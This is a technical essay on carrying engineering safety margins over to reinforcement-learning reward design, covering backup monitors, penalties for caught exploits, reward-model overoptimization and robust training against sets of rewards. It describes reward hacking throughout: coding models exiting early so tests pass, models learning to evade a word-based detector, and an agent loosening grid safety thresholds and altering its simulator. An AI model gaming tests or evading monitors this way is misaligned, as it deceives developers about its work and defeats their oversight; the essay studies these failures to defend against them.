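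Suppose a learned policy flies a drone towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The drone can speed up or brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. Before the next check, the policy could raise the speed to 10.5 metres per second and cover 1.03 metres. Braking from that speed takes another 11.03 metres, so the backup must take over if the drone is within about 12.1 metres of the wall. This guarantees that the drone stops in time under any policy, provided the sensors work and the brakes are as strong as the engineers assumed.

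If the designer rewarded only speed and forgot about walls, the policy might fly straight at them, but the backup would stop it each time. The flawed reward would make the drone less useful without making it crash. The developer would still need to count the backup's takeovers during training, because a policy that is not penalized for them may learn to rely on the backup and fly permanently at the edge of the safe region, much as the X-15's controller used up its gain margin.

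Littlewood and Strigini favour designs like this, with safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controller, because such designs reduce the reliability that anyone has to demonstrate for complex software. Under the guidelines for British nuclear plants at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety systems.

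A simple backup also makes shared failures easier to handle, because engineers may be able to argue that a very small program has no faults. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This bound holds even if the two programs' failures are correlated, because a perfect backup never fails. However, it assumes that the demands are not selected to expose the backup's faults. If training rewards a policy for getting past an imperfect backup, the policy may find a fault and exploit it repeatedly, so the 1% chance that the backup is imperfect becomes the more relevant number.

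For a coding model, the backup can be to reject the program, but a monitor that recognised every wrong program would already be the reward function the designer needed. The method is better suited to hazards that a designer can define without judging whether the work is correct. For example, an isolated test environment can stop any program from editing the test files, opening a network connection or deleting data, whatever the model has learned from the reward. Stopping must also be safe, because an agent that loses access halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

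### Standards for learned components in 2026

DO-178C is written for code that developers can trace back to requirements, but the individual weights of a neural network don't correspond to requirements. Tests that meet the standard's coverage rules also show little about a network, because it is mainly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and a single input can run nearly every statement.

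Regulators and standards bodies are working on alternatives. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, has been writing guidelines for aircraft systems with machine-learned parts (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish them in June 2026. The programme in EUROCAE's *WG-114* also includes a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in those guidelines, planned for June 2027.

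EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes its approach as based on risk and covering a system's whole life cycle. It proposed rules on trustworthy AI in 2025. The third issue of its concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026 and was still a proposal that September. Aviation therefore doesn't yet have a settled standard that a reward designer could adopt. In the meantime, run-time assurance is attractive because engineers can apply the existing rules to the monitor and the backup.

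### Whether anyone can write the specification

All of these methods need a specification, because without one a tester cannot tell which results are wrong and separate teams have nothing to program from. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should write one. In 2021 he called the rejection of safety practices from other engineering fields one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of documentation giving specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

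AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody could write an exact specification for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs an innovative company. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment such as a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to report, how often, and within what limits on noise and drift. But when Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, the modern cloud-computing business did not exist, so no document could have told him how to run one. An AGI is valuable in this role because it can work out what to do when nobody else knows.

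One possible answer is to specify only what the agent must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks this fails whether the developer wants the agent to follow the letter of the rules or their spirit. An agent that follows the letter will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the agent is meant to follow the spirit, one rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules, but nobody knows how to build an agent that reliably follows the spirit of either.

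The argument about loopholes assumes that the agent looks for them, and researchers disagree about this same assumption when they debate whether a trained system pursues reward. The argument about spirit also seems hasty. A well-meaning agent may still not know what its developers would want in a difficult case, and it could learn this from a longer document. A commenter on the essay points out that AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, and that these grow as the models become more capable.

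Another commenter suggests aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track before driving it fast in cold rain. The test results would be good evidence of how the car performs on the track, but engineers need to understand how the car works to predict what happens in the rain.

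Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than their language suggests. Byrnes regards the engineering practices as the bare minimum for a system that must work the first time in a new situation, and says somebody has to find a way to apply them to AGI, probably by specifying its motivation instead of its actions. They disagree mainly about open-ended agents. For the coding reward, a designer can specify what a sorting program should do, but a task like "make this company's software better" leaves most of the decisions to the model.

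### Cheaper proofs and the choice of property

Where a specification exists, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, which testing can't do. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI is now reducing that work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this because a language model's mistakes do little harm when it writes proofs. A small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, and the model can try again.

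Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes for 239 such tests, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

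This is a worst-case guarantee over a stated set, for real software at a scale that was impractical a few years ago. But the proofs establish only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that read every file incorrectly could satisfy this property, and so could a coding model's program that exits before the tests run.

A developer could make proofs part of the reward, giving a score of 1 only if the model supplies a program and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. This would prevent the model from earning reward for a program that passes the tests but violates the specification. The model could still earn reward for a program that meets the specification but doesn't do what the developer wants. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that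 always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. The developer must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Checking the proof would not reveal that this requirement is missing, because the proof for the empty list is valid.

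## What a safety margin on a reward function could mean

Software engineers can't make a program 50% stronger, but a reward is a number, so the most direct copy of a structural safety factor would be to multiply the reward for good work by 1.5. A flawed test harness that scores an early exit the same as good work would apply the multiplier to both.

### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every reward by 1.5 leaves the best policy unchanged. If two policies have expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the multiplication raises these to 1.2 and 0.9, and the first policy is still better. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this is true of any positive multiplier, however the environment responds to the agent's actions. The change is like writing a hanger's breaking load in pounds instead of kilonewtons.

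Multiplying every reward by 1.5 makes no difference in many current algorithms, because they divide rewards by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, which also grows by a factor of 1.5.

With a KL penalty and no such rescaling, the multiplier makes training less cautious. The optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β), so raising every r by 50% has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by 1.5. Suppose β is 0.2 and the reference policy never solves a particular problem, but one in 1,000 of its programs exits early. At the optimum, 13% of programs exit early without the multiplier and 64% with it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where β would be the temperature. The multiplier acts like cooling, which concentrates the policy on the programs that score highest.

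Adding a constant to every reward doesn't create a margin. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overstates every true reward by the same amount. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs correctly, so picking the output with the highest score does no harm. Errors matter when they favour some behaviours over others. A useful margin therefore has to compare two quantities, such as a difference in reward and the size of the scoring errors.

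### The gap between honest work and the best exploit

A designer could require honest solutions to outscore every exploit by a minimum amount. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) uses a requirement of this kind, in which the policy the designer wants must beat the alternatives by at least ε.

The coding reward has a gap of zero, because an honest solution and an early exit both earn 1. Suppose the designer adds a score from a reviewing model, which should give honest solutions 0.6 more than exits. If that score can be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, an exit might gain 0.2 while an honest solution loses 0.2. Together these errors can shrink the gap by 0.4, so the safety factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant scales the gap and the errors equally, so the safety factor stays the same.

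With a KL penalty, a small gap in reward between honest solutions and exits has a large effect. On a problem that the reference policy solves once in 100,000 attempts, exits outnumbered honest solutions by 100 to 1 when both earned the same reward. If an exit earned 0.8 instead of 1 and β were 0.02, honest solutions would outnumber exits by about 220 to 1 at the optimum.

The calculation relies on the error limit of 0.2, which is wrong if a misleading comment in the code can make the reviewing model give an exit full marks. The designer also cannot measure the gap without knowing the best exploit.

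### A penalty for exploits that the monitor catches

Suppose a monitor catches 20% of exploits and deducts a penalty from the reward for each one it catches. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, an exploit gains 1 and an honest attempt gains 0. The exploit breaks even at a penalty of 5, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. A safety factor of 1.5 raises the penalty to 7.5, so the exploit loses 0.5 on average.

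If training lowers the detection rate to 5%, the break-even penalty rises to 20 and the exploit pays again.

| Exploits caught | Break-even penalty | Average reward for an exploit at a penalty of 7.5 | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 13.3% | 7.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | +0.625 | 0.375 |

The detection rate can fall even if the model has no representation of the monitor. Suppose that out of every 100 exploits, 20 are of a kind the monitor always catches and 80 are of a kind it never catches. If the penalty reduces the first kind from 20 to 4 during training and the second kind stays at 80, the monitor catches 4 exploits in 84, or about 5%, down from 20%. Training has then used up the margin, as the X-15's adaptive controller did.

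This example also shows a problem with calculating the penalty from an average detection rate. The second kind of exploit earned the full reward from the start, and no penalty would have discouraged it.

Raising the penalty also takes more reward from honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flags. To restore a factor of 1.5 at 5% detection, the designer needs a penalty of 30. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest solutions, that penalty lowers the average reward for an honest solution by 0.6, compared with 0.15 at a penalty of 7.5.

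Penalties can work well when detection is reliable. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for studying reward hacking, a model can cheat only by editing a file, and automatically comparing the files reveals the change. Larger penalties during training also reduced hacking on other programming problems. For one model, its hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

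Few real exploits leave such a clear trace. *hacktrace* (2026) tried several detectors as training penalties and found that some kept working as training went on, but models learned to evade one that relied on the words in their programs. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore has to keep measuring the detection rate. Counting flags isn't enough, because the count falls both when exploits become rarer and when the detector misses more of them. Someone has to examine a sample of the programs the detector passed.

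### How search selects for scoring errors

How much error a reward function has to withstand depends on the optimizer. Suppose each candidate program's score is its true value plus a scoring error, where the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The average error over all candidates is zero, but a candidate usually needs both a high true value and a favourable error to get the highest score. If an optimizer draws 100 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, that candidate scores about 3.5 on average, of which about 1.8 is error. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, of which about 2.7 is error.

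*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that in this model the winner's extra score divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, they make up four fifths of the extra score. The best of 100 candidates then has an average error of 4.5 and an average true value of 1.1.

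The bias appears only in the programs that the optimizer selects, so a designer who checked the scorer on randomly chosen programs would not find it.

Under these assumptions, a safety factor could still be useful. The winner's error grows by about half when the number of candidates rises from 100 to 10,000, and it would take about 150 million candidates for the error to grow by half again. An allowance of 1.5 times the expected error would therefore cover a very large increase in search. More search also continues to help, because the winner's true value keeps rising.

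### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1. The largest error among 100 candidates then averages about 18, and the largest among 10,000 averages about 177. The same hundredfold increase in search now multiplies the average largest error by ten, so a safety factor of 1.5 gives almost no protection.

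*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may not help in this situation. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and having no more true value than it does.

For example, suppose a coding model's reward is its program's speedup over an old version, and a timer fault sometimes produces enormous figures. One program in 100 million from the reference policy scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such a program once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average reward by about 10 or more. Its divergence from the reference is about 0.01, and the other 99.9% of its programs are no better than before. If one reference program in a trillion scores above a million, a policy can get the same increase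 with a divergence of about 0.00015.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit if that value has no upper limit and the errors have light tails and are independent of it.

In tests of two open-source reward models, scores for text from an ordinary chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for inputs that would fool one of the models found none that would let a policy gain much reward while keeping its divergence low. A policy that used the best input 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

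Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of true value. They also point out that the policies in their proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, which training may not find. A bounded reward rules out this failure. The coding reward can never exceed 1, so a model can't raise its average much unless it exits early often. In the earlier example, a policy that always exited early had a divergence of 6.9. The exploit still raises the reward, but it is no longer almost undetectable from the divergence.

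### How much optimization to allow

Designers can also apply a margin to the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues studied the effect of optimization in 2022, using a large reward model's score, the gold score, in place of true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the large model's judgements. As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Independent normal errors can't cause that fall, so the proxies must have had other kinds of error.

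When Gao and colleagues picked the best of n outputs, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). A designer who stops at two thirds of that distance applies a safety factor of 1.5 and still gets 89% of the largest possible gain. Going to 1.5 times the peak distance leaves 75% of that gain, and going to twice the peak distance leaves none. The curve for reinforcement learning was flatter, with 94% of the largest gain at two thirds of the peak distance and 89% at 1.5 times.

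This margin is much like a structural one, since it gives up little and protects against a mistake about where the limit is. Some of the results also suggest that a limit could carry over between models, because policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. But reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection, so a limit set for one method would be wrong for the other. The KL penalty acted mainly like early stopping and did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence.

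*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. More recent experiments show the same divergence between proxy and independent scores in other settings. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of grading criteria, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the cheap judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward reached 0.50 as its answers became less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning.

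| Experiment | Earlier independent score | Later independent score |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | 31.2% near step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | 67.5% near step 200 | about 46% at step 600 |
| *What Broke & Why* | 26.8% at step 500 | 19.9% at step 1,000 |
| *Better Call Reward* | 50.0% at step 15 | 33.3% at step 45 |

The decline starts at very different points, so a designer can't use a standard number of training steps as a limit. Divergence may not give much warning either. In *Better Call Reward*, the recorded divergence was below 0.01 at all three early checkpoints, so a developer relying on it would have seen little cause for concern. However, the test set had only 84 questions, and divergence over a whole answer may be much larger than the recorded figure, since training software often reports it per token.

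Updating the proxy doesn't necessarily prevent over-optimization. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a proxy trained only on numerical scores was over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. True reward also may not rise to a single peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can fall from the start, or fall and then improve.

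Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a way to set the limit before training. They consider a proxy learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a policy whose divergence from the reference is at most K. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the reference policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

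Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the logarithm is about 2.6 for 600 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000. So 500 times as much data lets a designer use little more than three times the divergence, and raises the limit on the gain from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Divergence above this logarithm can't raise the limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the proxy.

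In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the highest gold score grew with the data at about the predicted rate. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of the logarithm. A designer could estimate the useful divergence from the amount of data and then divide it by a safety factor. However, p would be hard to estimate. The experiments also used a language model instead of human judges and did not train policies by reinforcement learning.

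Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider much stronger optimization. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

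In the same framework, Marklund and colleagues prove that even when the designer can supply only a little information, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree does better than not optimizing at all. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their proof doesn't show how to find the right level of optimization. The catastrophe result also assumes that what the agent learns about one group of outcomes gives it no information about the others. Their formula multiplies the proxy reward by the level of optimization, so multiplying the reward by 1.5 would increase the pressure that they recommend limiting.

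### Wind, traffic and attackers

The load that wind and traffic put on a bridge doesn't depend on which beams are weak. A storm may happen to hit the bridge at its weakest point, but the resulting damage doesn't make the next storm more likely to hit there. Engineers can therefore estimate the load from weather and traffic records without knowing the bridge's weak points.

Security engineers can't treat attacks this way. In *AI safety mindset*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts a bridge engineer, who has to find one design that stands up, with a cryptographer, who has to find a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. A design that has defeated every attack so far may still fail against the next one.

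Adding components to a security design can also weaken it. In 1926, the German Enigma cipher machine gained an extra wheel called a reflector. The reflector added scrambling, but it also meant that the machine never encrypted a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers. A reward designer can make a similar mistake by adding criteria. Yang and colleagues point out that if every rubric rewards good organisation, a model can learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains.

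Cryptographers use key length as a numerical margin, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. A longer key protects against an attacker who tries every key, but it may be of little use if the cipher itself has a flaw. The allowance for scoring errors has the same weakness, because it protects against more search through known kinds of error but may not protect against a new kind of exploit.

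Yudkowsky argues that strong optimization causes many of the same problems as an intelligent attacker, even though a well-designed AI shouldn't be an adversary. Ordinary reinforcement learning falls somewhere between an attacker and the wind load on a bridge. The training algorithm doesn't plan an attack, but unlike wind, it makes successful exploits more common.

Some reinforcement learning researchers already use the term "safety margin", with random actions as the load. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the number of random actions a trained agent can take before its expected loss of reward exceeds a chosen limit. In the video game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred at the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so a human supervisor could concentrate on those moments. This margin measures the agent's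 tolerance for random mistakes and assumes the reward measures performance correctly. It doesn't show how the agent would perform if training favored behavior that exploits errors in the reward.

### Safety margins in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety margins, but it applies them to the risks of a model, whether finished or in development, rather than to its reward function. The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

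Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable and include a safety margin in that decision. The margin has to take account of three sources of uncertainty:

- the risk itself may grow, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example if the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do;
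- the safeguards may be less effective than expected, for example if someone gets round them.

These correspond fairly closely to a heavier load, a faulty calculation and weaker material in structural engineering. But the measure gives no number for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Companies also choose how much risk to accept, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must set the criteria in advance, so they can't relax them when a model is ready for release.

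Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The company thinks its tests may understate the model's ability by 10 percentage points and that better tools could soon add another 5. It could allow for both by introducing the safeguards when the measured score reaches 35%.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to report its safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A reward designer could do the same for a penalty. The justification for the penalty of 7.5 would no longer hold if the monitor caught less than 13.3% of any one kind of exploit.

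## Training against a set of possible reward functions

A robust controller has to stabilise every plant in its uncertainty set, not just the plant in the engineer's model. Reward designers can similarly describe a set of reward functions, any of which might be the true one, and train a policy that does acceptably under all of them. If the set leaves out the true reward, the policy isn't guaranteed to do acceptably under it, and if the set is very large, no policy can do well under every member.

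### Why the set needs limits

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable if every possible policy counts. The argument is simple when policies can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and both are scaled so that the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose also that some policy scores 0.7 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. A coin toss that picks the best policy 60% of the time and the worst policy 40% of the time scores 0.6 on both. Switching from the coin toss to the policy that scores 0.7 and 0.5 raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable unless each policy's proxy score equals its true score.

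A simpler proxy can be safe when there are fewer policies to consider. In the same paper's example, a robot's owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot's plan must be a fixed list of rooms, but hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Switching to cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, raises its proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers its true reward from 1.5 to 0.6.

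Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds for the set of all policies that come close to the maximum reward, and for the set of all policies that choose the same action almost every time. They say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a harmful change of policy even if training would be very unlikely to make it. They advise limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A designer can also limit which reward functions might be the true one.

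### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Developers who use a KL penalty already train against a set of reward functions, whether or not they mean to. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the policy with the highest penalised reward is also the best policy against an imaginary adversary who alters the reward.

The adversary sees the policy and subtracts an amount Δr(y) from the reward for each program y. A negative amount raises the reward. The adversary's choices for a problem x must satisfy

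$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\Delta r(y)/\beta\big)\le 1$$

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The most damaging choice is

$$\Delta r(y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The adversary lowers the reward for each program in proportion to the logarithm of how much more often the trained policy writes it than the reference policy does. If the trained policy writes a program ten times as often, its reward falls by 2.3β, and if it writes the program a tenth as often, the reward rises by the same amount. Brekelmans and colleagues write the weight as 1/β rather than β, so in their notation the reduction is (1/β) log(π/π_ref).

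This change, averaged over the programs that the trained policy writes, equals β times the KL divergence. The policy's reward under the worst alteration therefore equals its penalised reward, and its reward under any other alteration in the set is at least as high.

More protection reduces reward. In one test, an agent crossed a grid to collect a pill worth 5 points, losing a point whenever it stepped in water. A strong penalty made its policy robust to large changes in the reward but lowered its penalised reward. When the penalty was weak, the agent headed almost straight for the pill and was robust only to small changes.

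For the coding reward, this set is a poor match for the likely errors. Suppose the reference policy exits early once in 1,000 programs. The constraint lets the adversary lower the reward for early exits by at most β ln 1000, which is 0.14 when β is 0.02, but the real error is 1. A reduction that large is possible only if β is above 0.145, about seven times the highest value that Golechha and colleagues tried. Even at 0.2, the adversary would have to raise the reward for all other programs by about 0.03 to compensate. The set never contains a reward function that differs from the proxy only by scoring some programs lower, which is the correction required for a harness with an exploit.

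### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues instead assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation, r, over the reference policy's behaviour. The proxy can then be badly wrong only about things the reference policy rarely does.

To measure how far training has moved the policy, they use the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

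The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour common. For a policy that always exits early, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. The ratio is even greater for the timer fault that illustrated heavy-tailed errors, where the KL divergence is about 0.01 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the policies' choices in each situation can miss a large change. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

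Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

To prove this, we put both rewards in standard units and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the remainder contributes at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest is r times the true gain.

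The training method based on this bound, ORPO, subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on merging traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, a tomato-watering robot and a chatbot. For the chatbot, a large reward model served as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. Without any penalty, all five trained policies ended with less true reward than the reference policy. On insulin, the reference policy's true reward was −72,600, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. Training with a KL penalty on the choice of actions gave −73,400, and training with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600. For the chatbot, where occupancy and choice of action are equivalent, the improvement over the KL penalty was small, from 16.81 to 16.94. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding it required the true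 reward, which a designer would not normally have.

### Maximising the worst true reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever true reward would be worst for it, out of all those that have a correlation of r with the proxy. This is a max–min problem, and it is the closest counterpart in reward design to robust control.

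In standard units, any true reward in the set equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a hidden part that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The adversary can choose only the hidden part. Training has moved the policy a distance of √χ² from the reference, and G of that distance is in the direction of higher proxy reward. By Pythagoras's theorem, the movement in all other directions is √(χ² − G²). The adversary does the most harm by choosing a hidden part that falls as fast as possible in the direction of that sideways movement. The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore

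$$rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$$

Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the divergence is 2. The guaranteed gain is then 0.8 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 standard deviations. If training continues until the proxy gain is 2 and the divergence is 10, the guaranteed gain falls to 1.6 − 0.6 × √6, or about 0.13. The proxy gain has doubled, but the guarantee has shrunk by about a third, so on this measure the developer should have stopped earlier.

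The older bound gives almost the same answers here, 0.19 and 0.13. Both bounds are positive exactly when G exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so they guarantee that the same policies beat the reference policy. For other policies, the two bounds can differ greatly. With r at 0.3, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 10, the new bound allows a loss of 2.6 standard deviations and the older one a loss of 6.7.

The formula can distinguish honest work from an exploit with the same score. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.998, the reference policy wrote 300 correct programs, 699 failures and one early exit. One trained policy might write only passing programs, in the same ratio of 300 correct to one exit, and another might always exit early. Both score 1 on the tests. The first has a guaranteed gain of 1.52 standard deviations. The second has a divergence of 999 and a worst-case loss of 0.65 standard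 deviations. This is exactly the loss that would occur, because true reward would fall from 0.3 to 0.

But the guarantee only compares the trained policy with the reference policy, which may be very poor at a hard problem. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and exits early once in 1,000. The correlation is only about 0.1. A policy that writes only passing programs, with correct solutions and early exits in the same ratio as before, will exit early 99% of the time. Its true reward still rises from 0.00001 to about 0.01, so the formula gives it a positive guarantee. This policy doesn't count as reward hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use.

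### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments, training only on the proxy. They put rewards in standard units for the worst-case figures in the table, so the reference policy scores 0.

| Environment (r used) | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
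| Traffic (0.3) | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (0.9) | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot (0.4) | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max–min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments, and more than ORPO in two. Its worst case was better than ORPO's in all five, though part of that difference came from estimating the divergence more carefully. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same improved estimate, its worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 on insulin and reached −1.09 on tomatoes, better than the max–min policy's, but was still −13,500 on traffic.

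The paper also averages results over many possible true rewards. The traffic and pandemic tests used 1,000 reward functions drawn at each of several correlation levels. The max–min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, and the reference policy had the lowest average. In a smaller tomato test with 20 altered rewards, the max–min policy had the highest average at every level.

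These averages are better evidence for the method than the worst-case figures, which are all negative. The reference policy scores 0 in the worst case, so by that standard it would have been safer not to train. An exact solution to the max–min problem could not score below 0, because the policy could stay at the reference. Training must therefore have stopped well short of the best policy under the max–min objective. True reward did increase, but the worst-case guarantee does not imply those gains.

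### Estimating the correlation

The designer has to supply r, and the result is very sensitive to its value. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in every environment except the chatbot. In 23 of the 36 cases, the max–min policy ended with less true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 improved true reward. ORPO did about as badly at the matching penalty weights, although those weights covered only a narrow part of the range normally searched for ORPO.

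Liu and colleagues chose r without using the true reward, by picking the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. The policies chosen this way improved on the reference policy. However, r also determines how much harm the adversary can do, so returns at different values of r are not strictly comparable, and the rule may not work elsewhere.

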